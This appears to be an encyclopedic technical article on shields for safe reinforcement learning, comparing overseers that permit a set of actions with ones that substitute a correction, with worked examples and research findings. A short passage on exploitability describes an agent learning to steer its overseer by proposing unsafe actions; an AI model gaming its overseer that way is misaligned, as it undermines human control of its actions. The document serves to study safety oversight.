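# Overseers that permit a set of actions versus overseers that prescribe one correction

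## Two ways to overrule an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a robot crossing a room, a program playing a game, or a language model running commands on a computer. At each step, the agent chooses one of the *actions* available in its current *state*, which is everything about its situation that matters for what to do next. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose. A policy can name a single action for each state, but often it gives every available action a probability, and the agent picks at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, the environment also returns a number after each action, called the *reward*, and the agent adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over time.

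An agent that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, and some mistakes are too harmful to make even once. Designers therefore often add an *overseer*, which is a person, a program or another model that can stop or change an action before it takes effect. The overseer can work by permission, allowing certain actions and letting the agent choose among them, or by prescription, replacing a bad action with one of its own. Shields, which are safety components that engineers compute from a safety rule and a model of the environment, exist in both forms. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in the *Communications of the ACM*, explains that the learning algorithm keeps the final decision if the shield gives it a list of safe actions, but not if the shield overwrites unsafe ones. The article traces the permission idea to supervisory control theory, a branch of control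 engineering from the 1980s in which a high-level controller may disable some actions of a lower-level one.

### Sets, checks and corrections

An overseer that permits actions can show the agent the whole *permitted set* before the agent chooses. It can also wait for the agent to propose an action and then allow or deny it, which is an *allow/deny check*. For example, a coding assistant may ask its user for approval before running a command. There is still a permitted set in this case, but the agent only learns whether each action it proposes is in it. A *correction* is a single action that the overseer executes or supplies in place of the agent's own.

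*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives a notation that fits permitted sets, allow/deny checks and corrections. A safety function $\varphi(s,a)$ equals 1 if the overseer has verified action $a$ as safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The permitted set is every action for which $\varphi(s,a)=1$. An allow/deny check is one evaluation of $\varphi$. A correction also needs a replacement function $\psi(s)$, which returns a safe action whenever the proposed one fails.

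Suppose a robot is at the top of a staircase. It can move forward, move left, move right or stop, and its policy gives these actions probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Moving forward would send it down the stairs, but the other three actions are safe.

If the overseer shows the robot the permitted set {left, right, stop}, the usual way to apply it is *action masking*: remove the forbidden actions before the draw and rescale the probabilities of the rest so that they again sum to 1. As a formula,

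$$\pi_m(a|s) = \varphi(s,a)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\sum_{a' \text{ permitted}} \pi(a'|s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the original policy and $\pi_m$ the masked one. The permitted actions hold 0.5 of the probability between them, so dividing by 0.5 gives left 0.4, right 0.4 and stop 0.2. Left is still twice as likely as stop, just as it was before.

If the overseer instead waits for the draw and changes "forward" to "stop", all of forward's 0.5 probability moves to stop, and the result is left 0.2, right 0.2, stop 0.6. The robot is exactly as safe as under masking, but it now stops most of the time, although its own policy favoured stopping least.

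Krasowski and colleagues call this kind of correction *action replacement*, since the substitute need not resemble the proposal. The overseer can choose the substitute by a fixed failsafe rule, as here, or draw it at random from the safe actions. A random draw would split forward's 0.5 probability equally among the three safe actions, raising their probabilities to roughly 0.37, 0.37 and 0.27. Their other form of correction, *action projection*, executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. This makes sense if the robot is choosing a speed, because the overseer can lower the speed to the highest safe value. It makes little sense for the four moves above, because neither "left" nor "stop" is clearly closer to "forward".

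The effect of an allow/deny check on the probabilities depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose the robot draws again. Half of its first draws pass, and the other half lead to a second draw with the same odds, and so on. Left then has a probability of $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.2 + \dots = 0.4$, and the whole distribution matches the masked one. This takes two proposals per step on average. If the robot instead stands still after a refusal, the probabilities are left 0.2, right 0.2, and stop 0.6, the same as under a correction to "stop", even though nobody prescribed one.

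| What the overseer does | Forward | Left | Right | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Shows the permitted set (masking) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Denies "forward", robot draws again | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Denies "forward", robot stands still | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Corrects "forward" to "stop" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Corrects "forward" to a random safe action | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

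There is also an intermediate arrangement, which *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes as a variant of the correcting shield. The agent submits a ranked list of actions, and the system executes the highest-ranked safe one. If the robot's list is forward, left, stop, right, and forward is unsafe but left is safe, the robot goes left. The overseer overrules the robot's first choice, but the robot's own ranking determines the replacement.

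Practical constraints often determine which response a designer can use. To permit a set of actions, the overseer must check every action before the agent moves, which takes little computation when there are only four. When there are many actions, or continuous ones, Krasowski and colleagues note that masking needs an efficient way to find a sufficiently large safe set. If the method can verify only one or a few actions, they add, the agent has too little left to explore and cannot learn properly. Where time is too short to compute the set, they regard the failsafe correction as the only feasible replacement. The agent must also be able to take a set as input. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, some common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, but a permitted set can be hard to integrate with algorithms that lack such a version, whereas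 overwriting an action is generally easy.

### How much a response can convey

A learning agent can use the overseer's response as information, and the three responses differ in how much information they can carry. This can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Each of the robot's four actions is either permitted or not, which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations. The robot must do something, which rules out the empty set, and identifying one of the remaining 15 permitted sets takes $\log_2 15 \approx 3.9$ bits. A correction specifies one of the four actions, which conveys up to 2 bits (counting the case where the overseer chooses the action the robot had already proposed). An allow/deny check conveys at most 1 bit.

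It may help to see the same count from the robot's side. Before any response, a robot that knows nothing about the overseer has 15 candidate sets to consider:

- A refusal of "forward" leaves 7 of them, the non-empty sets made from the other three actions.
- A correction from "forward" to "stop" leaves 4, provided that the overseer only ever supplies permitted actions. Forward is out and stop is in, but left and right could each be either.
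- Seeing the permitted set leaves 1.

The gap grows quickly with the number of actions, because each added action doubles the number of possible permitted sets but adds only one possible correction. With 20 actions, a permitted set can carry almost 20 bits of information and a correction about 4.3.

These figures are maximums. A response provides that much information only if the agent considers all the possible responses equally likely beforehand, which it usually doesn't. For example, a robot that already knows that left, right and stop are permitted, and is unsure only about forward, can get at most one bit about the permitted set from any of the three responses.

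### What the count misses

The permitted set scores much higher by this count, which measures only how many different responses the overseer could have given. The count leaves out preference among the safe actions, which a correction can convey and a permitted set cannot. A person who replaces "forward" with "stop" has also chosen stop over left and right, which the set {left, right, stop} would not show.

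Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, make this idea exact. They treat human feedback of many kinds, including corrections and switching a robot off, as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes more or less rationally according to what the person wants. In the version of their model for single actions, the probability that the person chooses option $c$ from the options $C$ is

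$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, Q(c'))}.$$

Here $Q(c)$ is the long-run value of the action to the person, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows, the person becomes nearly certain to pick the best option. The robot can apply Bayes' rule to this formula to infer, from the choice it observed, what the person probably values.

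In the staircase example, suppose the robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. Either the person is indifferent among the safe actions, so that left, right and stop all have value 0, or the person is cautious and gives stop the value 2 and left and right the value 0. Under both hypotheses, forward is so bad that its term in the sum is negligible. With $\beta = 1$, an indifferent person would choose "stop" with probability 1/3, and a cautious one with probability $e^2/(e^2+2) \approx 0.79$. After one correction to "stop", the robot's belief that the person is cautious should rise from 0.5 to $0.79/(0.79+0.33) \approx 0.70$. If the person had instead shown the robot the permitted set, the belief would have stayed at 0.5, because both kinds of person permit the same three actions.

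The inference depends heavily on what the options were. The robot never observes the set of options, so it has to assume one, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to wrong conclusions about reward. Suppose the person had only an emergency button. They could only stop the robot or let it roll down the stairs, and both the indifferent and the cautious person would press the button almost every time. The correction would then give no evidence of a preference among left, right and stop, and a robot that updated to 0.70 would have made a mistake. The same mistake is possible with an automatic overseer whose failsafe is always "stop", because its designer may have chosen that action for simplicity, without considering whether left was better here.

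Researchers in reward learning, the field that infers people's goals from their behaviour, have read corrections both widely and narrowly. Under the wide reading, the person chose this correction over all the others available. Under the narrow one, which Jeon and colleagues list separately as "improvement", the correction is only better than what the robot was doing. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) adopts the narrow reading and treats a correction as a local comparison with the robot's own trajectory (its sequence of states and actions). For the staircase, this means "stop is better than forward", with no ranking of left or right. The narrow reading seems safer when the robot does not know what else the overseer could have done, but it discards information when the person did have a free choice.

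### Where permission and prescription meet

An overseer that only permits actions can still impose its preference for stop by leaving left and right out of the permitted set. The set is then {stop}, and masking gives stop probability $0.1/0.1 = 1$. The result is the same for any other policy. If a policy gives stop zero probability, the masking formula divides zero by zero. For that case, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, adopt the convention that the agent draws uniformly from the permitted set, which here again means stop. A permitted set with one member is therefore a prescription, though the overseer has to forbid two harmless actions to make it.

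An overseer that permits a set of actions can prescribe a correction by picking one action from that set. Cano Córdoba (2025) builds correcting shields this way in the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, using a score to choose the replacement action. One score is the length of the shortest path from a state to an unsafe one, so the correction tends to move the agent away from danger. Another is the longest delay in the agent's observations under which it could still stay safe. Neither score reflects the agent's goal, but a designer could use one that does.

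A correcting overseer can also be converted into a permitted set, which Heck and colleagues define as all the actions the overseer leaves unchanged. In the staircase example, the overseer leaves left, right and stop unchanged and replaces forward with stop, so the permitted set is {left, right, stop}. Finding this set requires the overseer's responses to all four actions.

The two conversions are not inverses. Three overseers that turn "forward" into "stop", "left" and "right" respectively all yield the same permitted set, so it is impossible to tell from the set alone which one produced it. Cano Córdoba treats such overseers as equivalent in that they interfere with the same proposals. By the thesis's definition, a permitted set interferes when the agent, left unrestricted, would have taken a forbidden action, and a correction interferes when it overwrites a forbidden action. In both cases,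 the overseer interferes with the robot at the staircase in half of all draws. Counting interventions would therefore show no difference between a permitting and a correcting overseer that share a safety rule, because they differ in what the agent does next.

Some designs fall between the two kinds. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, define a shield that keeps a proposed action if it is permitted and otherwise returns the set of permitted alternatives. Like a correction, this response comes after the proposal, but it leaves a choice of actions. The shields of Heck and colleagues receive the agent's probabilities instead of a single drawn action, and may return different probabilities. Their standard repair is to rescale over the safe actions. In the staircase example, such an overseer formally replaces the agent's choice, but the resulting probabilities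 are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, exactly those of the masked policy. It is therefore more useful to classify overseers by whose preferences determine the replacement for a forbidden action than by when they respond.

### Four questions about an overseer

The most direct of the four ways the two kinds of oversight can differ is *autonomy*, which is how much of what happens still depends on the agent's own policy. Cano Córdoba describes the two extremes. A "transparent" shield permits every action and so never interferes, while an overseer that always substitutes an approved agent's action guarantees safety by replacing whatever the overseen agent chooses.

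*Over-conservatism* is when the overseer forbids or overrides acceptable actions. Some of it is hard to avoid, because an overseer can only permit what it can verify. If the robot's overseer cannot see whether the floor to the left is clear, it will permit only right and stop. Masking then gives right a probability of 0.67 and stop 0.33, even if going left was safe. The opposite ideal is a *maximally permissive* overseer, which forbids an action only if taking it would make the safety rule impossible to guarantee.

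*Exploitability* is how much the agent, or someone else, can gain by steering the overseer's decisions. A robot might learn that proposing "forward" near stairs reliably makes the overseer move it somewhere that benefits it, and a bystander might halt the robot with a dark mat that looks like a stairwell.

The *learning signal* is what an agent can learn from the overseer's response about how to act next time. It includes the bits and preferences counted above and the reward that follows. When the robot proposes "forward" and the overseer makes it stop, the robot receives the reward for stopping. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting that reward to the action the shield chose, since a robot that credits it to "forward" will learn that driving toward staircases is about as good as standing still.

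## A shield built in both forms from one safety rule

A permitting shield and a correcting shield can share a safety rule, a model of the environment and almost all of their construction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to build both. The running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learning agent opens and closes the inflow valve, and tries to save energy without knowing in advance how the water level affects the energy needed for heating. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second all the time. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the agent must also wait at least three seconds between switches of the valve.

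### From the rule to the winning region

The designer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. $G$ means "always" and $X$ means "at the next step". Most of the tank's rule reads

$$G(\text{level}>0)\wedge G(\text{level}<100)\wedge G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big).$$

One part of the rule requires that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for two more steps. A fourth part likewise requires the valve to stay open for two more steps after it opens.

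An algorithm then turns the formula into a *safety automaton*, a machine that reads the history step by step and enters an error state as soon as the rule is broken. For the tank, the automaton must track whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been so for one, two, or at least three seconds, which makes six cases.

The rule alone isn't enough to work out whether opening the valve now could cause an overflow later, so the designer also supplies an *abstraction*, a coarse model of what the environment might do next. It can leave out probabilities and anything irrelevant to the rule, such as the heater, but it must include every relevant behaviour of the real tank.

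The automaton and the abstraction define a game between the agent, which sets the valve, and the environment, which may pick any flow that the abstraction allows. The agent loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state. The *winning region* $W$ is the set of game states from which the agent can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does. An algorithm finds $W$ by starting with every state in which the rule still holds, then repeatedly removing states where every action might lead outside the remaining set, until no such state remains.

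The tank is small enough to do this by hand if the water moves in whole litres, as in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022). An open valve then changes the level by 0, +1 or +2 litres per step, and a closed valve changes it by 0 or −1. With 99 acceptable levels and six valve cases, the game starts with 594 states.

- The first pass removes six states. If the valve opened one or two steps ago and the level is 98 or 99, the valve must stay open and the tank may overflow. If it closed one or two steps ago and the level is 1, the tank may run dry.
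- The second pass removes three more, because they can lead to the states just removed: one step after opening at level 96 or 97, and one step after closing at level 2.
- The third pass finds nothing to remove, which leaves 585 states in $W$.

The game in the paper has 602 states, and there too all but a few are winning. The few losing states are the reason for solving the game. For example, a tank at 96 litres whose valve has just opened has not broken the rule, but it is already too late to rule out an overflow.

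If the real tank does something that the abstraction excludes, such as gaining three litres in one second, the game counts as won for the agent and the shield's guarantee no longer holds.

### One region, two kinds of output

The constructions diverge only once $W$ is known. Let $\delta(g,l,a)$ be the next game state when the current one is $g$, the shield observes $l$ and the agent takes action $a$. The *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of every action that stays in $W$:

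$$\lambda_{\text{pre}}(g,l)=\{a : \delta(g,l,a)\in W\}.$$

The *post-posed* shield receives a proposed action and outputs a single action. If the proposed action stays in $W$, the shield passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the shield substitutes $a'$, an arbitrary but fixed action that stays in $W$.

In the whole-litre tank, the preemptive shield gives these permitted sets:

| Valve position | Level in litres | Permitted set |
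|---|---|---|
| Closed for at least 3 steps | 1 | open |
| | 2 to 93 | open, close |
| | 94 to 99 | close |
| Open for at least 3 steps | 1 to 3 | open |
| | 4 to 97 | open, close |
| | 98 to 99 | close |
| Switched 1 or 2 steps ago | any level in $W$ | keep the current position |

Alshiekh and colleagues report the limits of 4 and 93 for their shield. Both follow from the three-second rule. Opening the valve commits the agent to three steps that may add 6 litres, which would raise the level from 93 to 99. Closing it commits the agent to three steps that may remove 3 litres, which would lower the level from 4 to 1.

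For this tank, the two shields always have the same effect on an unsafe proposal, because there are only two actions and forbidding one leaves only the other. Their effects can differ when at least two safe alternatives remain. Suppose a robot on a grid can move north, south, east or west, and there is a wall to the north. The preemptive shield permits the other three moves. The post-posed shield might replace every "north" with "south", even if the robot's goal is to the east, because its construction requires only that the replacement action $a'$ be safe.

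Alshiekh and colleagues therefore propose the intermediate arrangement, in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the first safe one. The shield picks an action of its own only if every action on the list is unsafe. If the agent always takes its favourite available action, a list of all the actions gives the same result as a permitted set, since the first safe entry is the action it would have picked from the set. A list with one entry gives the same result as an ordinary correction.

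A designer can add a post-posed shield to a finished policy without changing the policy. If the agent is still learning, the designer must also decide how to score an overruled proposal. The paper offers two options, a penalty or the reward that the substitute action earned. Either way, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

The paper also argues that if a learning algorithm converges without a shield, it will converge with one, because the shield and the environment together behave like a single ordinary environment. This generally requires the agent to observe the shield's state, which for the tank includes the time since the last switch. If the shield picks substitute actions at random, their probabilities must also stay constant over time.

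### What the 2017 experiments found

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four settings. In the first, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order on each of two grids. The 9-by-9 grid had bombs, on which the robot could not stay for more than two consecutive steps, and the 15-by-9 grid had a moving opponent. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.

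The paper reports no direct comparison of the preemptive and post-posed forms, but the length of the ranked list is a fair proxy. On the larger grid, the robot found the best path only when it submitted three ranked moves and received no penalty for unsafe ones. With a single proposal, or with penalties, it settled on a worse path. This fits the idea that an agent does better when the correction preserves more of its own preferences. But a robot with three ranked moves could update its estimates for up to four actions in one step, so it may instead have done better because it learned more from each intervention.

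In the second setting, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block in a world of 480 by 480 pixels. The shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. Each form of the shield took 2 seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

The third setting was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented all violations of its rules and left the learner's performance unchanged. The fourth setting was the water tank. Two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, reached an optimal policy there with or without a shield, but took much less time with one.

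These results show that a shield need not slow learning. They are weaker evidence about over-conservatism, because the grid worlds used exact models, so the shields did not need to forbid harmless moves.

### Why "never" has a largest permitted set

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields have *minimal interference*, meaning that they forbid an action only when they must. For any forbidden action, the proof constructs another environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, but where taking the action carries some probability of a later violation, whatever the agent does afterwards. A shield that has only this abstraction cannot distinguish the actual environment from the constructed one, so it has to forbid the action in both.

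In the post-posed form, minimal interference restricts when the shield intervenes but not which action it substitutes. A shield that sends the robot south whenever the robot proposes going north can satisfy the definition, however bad going south is for the robot's task.

*Maximal permissiveness* is the matching idea for permitted sets. Cano and colleagues define it for strategies, which assign a permitted set of actions to every history. A strategy is winning if it always permits at least one action and every path it allows satisfies the safety rule. A winning strategy is maximally permissive if it allows every path that any other winning strategy allows.

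Such a strategy exists for any rule of the form "never do X". No winning strategy can let the agent leave $W$, because the environment can force a violation once the agent is outside $W$. An agent that stays in $W$ never breaks the rule. Permitting every action that keeps the agent in $W$ is therefore a winning strategy, and it includes every other winning strategy.

Rules of the form "eventually do Y" generally have no largest strategy. Suppose a robot must eventually reach its charger, and at each step it can wait or move toward the charger. A strategy that permits five waits satisfies the rule, and so does one that permits six, or a million. Each is more permissive than the last. A strategy that includes all of them would have to permit every finite number of waits, which would let the robot wait forever. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) prove in *Permissive strategies* that a game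 has a largest winning strategy only if it is essentially a safety game, in which the strategy amounts to staying in $W$.

A deadline removes the problem. "Reach the charger within ten steps" is effectively a "never" rule, since any violation is visible after ten steps, and the shield's state can include the number of steps left. But the shield will forbid waiting when the deadline is close, even if an eleventh step would have been acceptable.

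Researchers have also looked for substitutes that need no deadline. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, keep the usual permitted sets for safety and add conditions on progress. Under one such condition, an agent that visits a certain state infinitely often must also take one of a given group of useful moves infinitely often. The agent can choose when to make progress, but no single step can violate the condition, so a shield that judges one action at a time cannot enforce it directly. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, instead score strategies by the average number or weight of the moves they block, so two strategies can be compared even when neither includes the other.

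### The older idea of a supervisor

The search for a largest permitted set goes back to supervisory control theory. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) describes a machine or process by the sequences of events it can generate. A supervisor may disable some events, called controllable, but it cannot disable the rest or force any event to happen. The paper shows that one can decide whether a suitable supervisor exists by finding the largest controllable set of sequences within the legal ones. *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* (Wonham and Ramadge) gives a way to compute that set for systems that a finite automaton can describe. The method starts with all legal sequences and applies the same reduction until nothing changes. The calculation of $W$ follows the same pattern.

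A supervisor in this theory only permits actions. Waga and colleagues trace the word "shield" to a different line of work, in which an enforcer overwrote any system output that broke a specification. The 2017 paper therefore combined both lines of work.

Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, asks whether a reinforcement learner restricted by a supervisor can still find the policy that would be best without restrictions. The answer can depend on whether the supervisor forbids an action permanently or only after certain histories. In a 4-by-4 grid, a rule against two consecutive moves to the right still lets the agent try "right" in a square that it enters by another route. A rule that allows "right" only after two consecutive moves up is more harmful, because the agent can never try "right" in the bottom two rows and may miss the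 best path. Chen's test for whether a rule preserves the best policy requires a known environment with no randomness, so it doesn't cover a tank with unpredictable flows.

### Rules about speed and acceleration

Many physical safety rules concern how a state changes over time. A car one metre from a wall is safe if parked, but not if it is moving fast. Cano and colleagues extend shields to limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). If one time step is the unit of time, speed is the difference between two consecutive positions, $s_t - s_{t-1}$, and acceleration is the difference between two consecutive speeds, $s_t - 2s_{t-1} + s_{t-2}$. They call a limit on speed a rule of order 1, on acceleration order 2, and on jerk order 3.

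Suppose a car on a numbered road must not pass position 9, and can change its speed by at most 1 per step. If it arrived at position 7 at speed 2, it can move 1 and then stop at 8. If it arrived at speed 3, it must move at least 2 and then at least 1, which takes it to 10. Whether position 7 is safe depends on the car's speed, so the shield has to track the previous position as well as the current one.

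A shield for a rule of order $k$ needs to store at most the last $k$ states, including the current one, and for some rules no smaller memory is enough. The proof that some rules need this much memory uses a game in which the agent sees a bit, passes through a corridor of $k-1$ identical cells and must then reproduce the bit. A shield that stores only the corridor states cannot determine which answer to permit. These rules still have a largest permitted set, because they remain "never" rules once the shield's state includes recent positions.

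The shield needs more computation because of the extra memory. For a limit on jerk and the lower orders on a 40-by-40 grid, a basic method took 39.7 seconds and about 2.4 gigabytes of memory, while the improved methods took under 2 seconds and about 220 megabytes. One improved method solves the speed limit first and then adds acceleration and jerk. It saved the most when the early limits eliminated many states, but could still exceed the one-minute time limit when they eliminated none.

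In simulations, shields with higher-order limits also kept vehicles further from the lower-order limits, and the vehicles drove more slowly and avoided sharp turns. The shields were maximally permissive, so they were only as cautious as the stated rule required. But if the designer sets the jerk limit lower than passengers need, the shield will still enforce it.

### Where over-conservatism comes from

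A maximally permissive shield can still forbid many harmless actions, because it is maximal only for its own model and rule. In the water tank, the shield forbids opening the valve at 94 litres because three steps of maximum inflow and no outflow would fill the tank. In the version by Waga and colleagues, inflows of 1 and 2 litres are equally likely, and so are outflows of 0 and 1. The chance of gaining 2 litres in each of three steps is $(1/4)^3 = 1/64$, or about 1.6%, so the shield forbids an action that would be harmless more than 98% of the time.

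A poor model can make a shield too conservative in a different way. Waga and colleagues study agents that start without a model and infer one from experience as they learn. Early on, the standard inference method often treats two situations as alike on little evidence, and so marks safe actions as unsafe. The shield then blocks the exploration that would have corrected the mistake. Waga and colleagues instead treat situations as alike only when a long stretch of experience supports it, and they permit actions that the agent has never tried. This lets the agent explore more, but the shield reduces unsafe events during training without eliminating them.

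Designers who do know the probabilities can choose to accept some risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced shields for this case. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, provide a current implementation, a Python library called TempestPy. It defines the risk of an action as the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

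$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V_{\min}(s'),$$

where $V_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from state $s'$. The preemptive shield permits every action whose risk is at most a threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones. The post-posed shield applies the same test and lets the designer choose the substitute, which could be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action that the agent itself values most. The last option brings a correction close to the agent's own choice from the permitted set. Pranger and Könighofer warn that corrections may bias the learning signal.

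For the tank, the formula gives the risk of opening the valve as 0 at 93 litres, 0.016 at 94, 0.11 at 95 and 0.34 at 96. A threshold of 0.01 leaves the original shield unchanged. A threshold of 0.05 permits opening at 94 litres, and a threshold of 0.2 also permits it at 95.

A threshold on each action does not cap the total risk, though. If the agent repeatedly opens the valve at 94 litres, the chance of at least one overflow passes 50% at the 45th opening. Heck and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier type of probabilistic shield, which limits how much risk each action may add but does not account for the risk the agent has already taken.

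Pranger and Könighofer tested preemptive shields in two small grid worlds, averaging over five training runs for each setting. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles near lava. Depending on the tile, it could slip north or south with a probability of 0.1. They tried thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. With either shield, the agent earned high reward early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

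The second world contained an adversary that could catch the agent, and the threshold was 0. The shield's model allowed the adversary to make the worst possible move at any time, although the adversary actually patrolled a fixed route. The shielded agent still learned quickly to reach its goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the adversary reliably. Strictness thus did little visible harm in either world, but both worlds were small. TempestPy currently has to list every state of its model, so a large environment would need a coarser abstraction, which could cause more false alarms.

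Heck and colleagues measured how much a strict threshold can restrict an agent's actions. In one test, an agent crossed a slippery 5-by-3 corridor with a pit, and its policy gave it a 12.5% chance of falling in. If the designer accepts a risk of up to 20%, this agent needs no shield. A classical shield, which permits no avoidable risk, allowed only 2% of the agent's actions. A shield that Heck and colleagues built from logs of the agent's behaviour allowed 96.8% and still guaranteed the 20% limit. At a 5% limit, this shield also allowed only 2%. The gain also depended on the agent. For one that moved at random, the new shield allowed 21.5% of actions at the 20% limit, compared with 11.6% for the classical shield.

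Accepting some risk also means that there may be no largest permitted set, even for a "never" rule. Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where no shield can both guarantee the limit and allow every acceptable policy. In their example, the agent moves at random to one of two states, each with a safe action and a fatal one. With equal odds and a limit of 50%, a policy may choose the fatal action in either state but not in both. The shield observes only the state the agent reaches, so it cannot determine what the policy would have done in the other. It has to permit the fatal action in one state and forbid it in the other, or divide the allowed risk between the two.

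Someone or something must therefore decide which acceptable policies to exclude. The shields built from logs do this by going through the recorded choices in order and permitting each one that keeps the total risk within the limit. Heck and colleagues point out that a useless choice early in the log can use up the risk that a useful one would have needed later.

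## Three safety methods compared on a simulated quadrotor

Alshiekh and colleagues built permitting and correcting shields from the same rule but reported no direct comparison between them. Krasowski and colleagues ran such a comparison in simulation, mainly on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. They gave action masking, action replacement and action projection the same set of safe states, so that differences in the results would come from how each method handles unsafe actions.

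### What each method does to a continuous action

The staircase robot had four actions, but a drone's thrust can take any value in a range. Suppose the thrust command runs from −1 to 1 and the overseer has verified that values from −0.5 to 0.5 are safe. The policy draws its proposals from a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so half of them are above the verified range.

Replacement executes

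$$a^{\varphi}=\begin{cases}a & \text{if }\varphi(s,a)=1\\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\psi(s)$ is again a random or failsafe substitute. Projection executes the closest safe action,

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \text{dist}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{subject to }\varphi(s,\hat a)=1.$$

The direct counterpart of masking the staircase robot would be *truncation*, which cuts the bell curve off at 0.5 and scales up what remains. Krasowski and colleagues found no existing method for masking continuous actions and proposed a simpler one, which squeezes the whole action range $\mathbb{A}$ into the permitted set $\mathbb{A}_\varphi$. If $\mathbb{A}$ runs from $l$ to $u$ and $\mathbb{A}_\varphi$ from $l_\varphi$ to $u_\varphi$, a proposal $a$ becomes

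$$l_\varphi+\frac{a-l}{u-l}\,(u_\varphi-l_\varphi).$$

In the example, this halves every proposal. A thrust of 0.9 becomes 0.45, but a thrust of 0.4, which was already safe, also becomes 0.2. The methods therefore lead to quite different behaviour from the same policy (ignoring the 0.6% of proposals above 1):

| Method | Average thrust | Exactly 0.5 | Below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 0.50 | 0% | 0.6% |
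| Projection | 0.42 | 50% | 0.6% |
| Random replacement | 0.17 | 0% | 26% |
| Truncation | 0.34 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Squeezing | 0.25 | 0% | 0.6% |

Projection puts half of the probability on the edge of the safe set. Random replacement spreads that half over the whole set, so the drone uses negative thrust about a quarter of the time, although its policy almost never proposes it. A failsafe controller that always chose 0 would put half of the probability on 0. Truncation keeps the relative odds of the safe actions, and squeezing keeps the shape of the policy's probability curve but makes it narrower.

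The methods also change what an unsafe proposal earns. Under random replacement, every unsafe proposal in a given state has the same expected reward, which is the average over the substitutes:

$$r_r(s)=\sum_{\tilde a\in\mathbb{A}_\varphi(s)}\pi_r(\tilde a|s)\,r(s,\tilde a),$$

where $\pi_r$ gives the probability of each substitute (for continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum). Suppose 0.5 is the best safe thrust. Under projection, the agent gets it by proposing 0.5 or anything higher. Under random replacement, it has to propose 0.5 itself, because a higher proposal earns only the average. The replacement agent thus has an incentive to stop making unsafe proposals, while the projection agent has none.

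### Four ways to record a corrected step

A learning algorithm stores a record of each step, consisting of the state, the action, the next state and the reward. If the overseer changes the action, the designer has to decide which action goes into the record. Krasowski and colleagues compare four options:

- the proposed action, with the reward that the executed action earned;
- the proposed action, with that reward minus a penalty for triggering the overseer;
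- the executed action, with its reward;
- both the penalised proposal and the executed action, as two records.

The best option depends on the learning algorithm. *On-policy* algorithms learn only from actions that their current policy has drawn. The best known is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which builds on the policy gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,A(s,a)\big].$$

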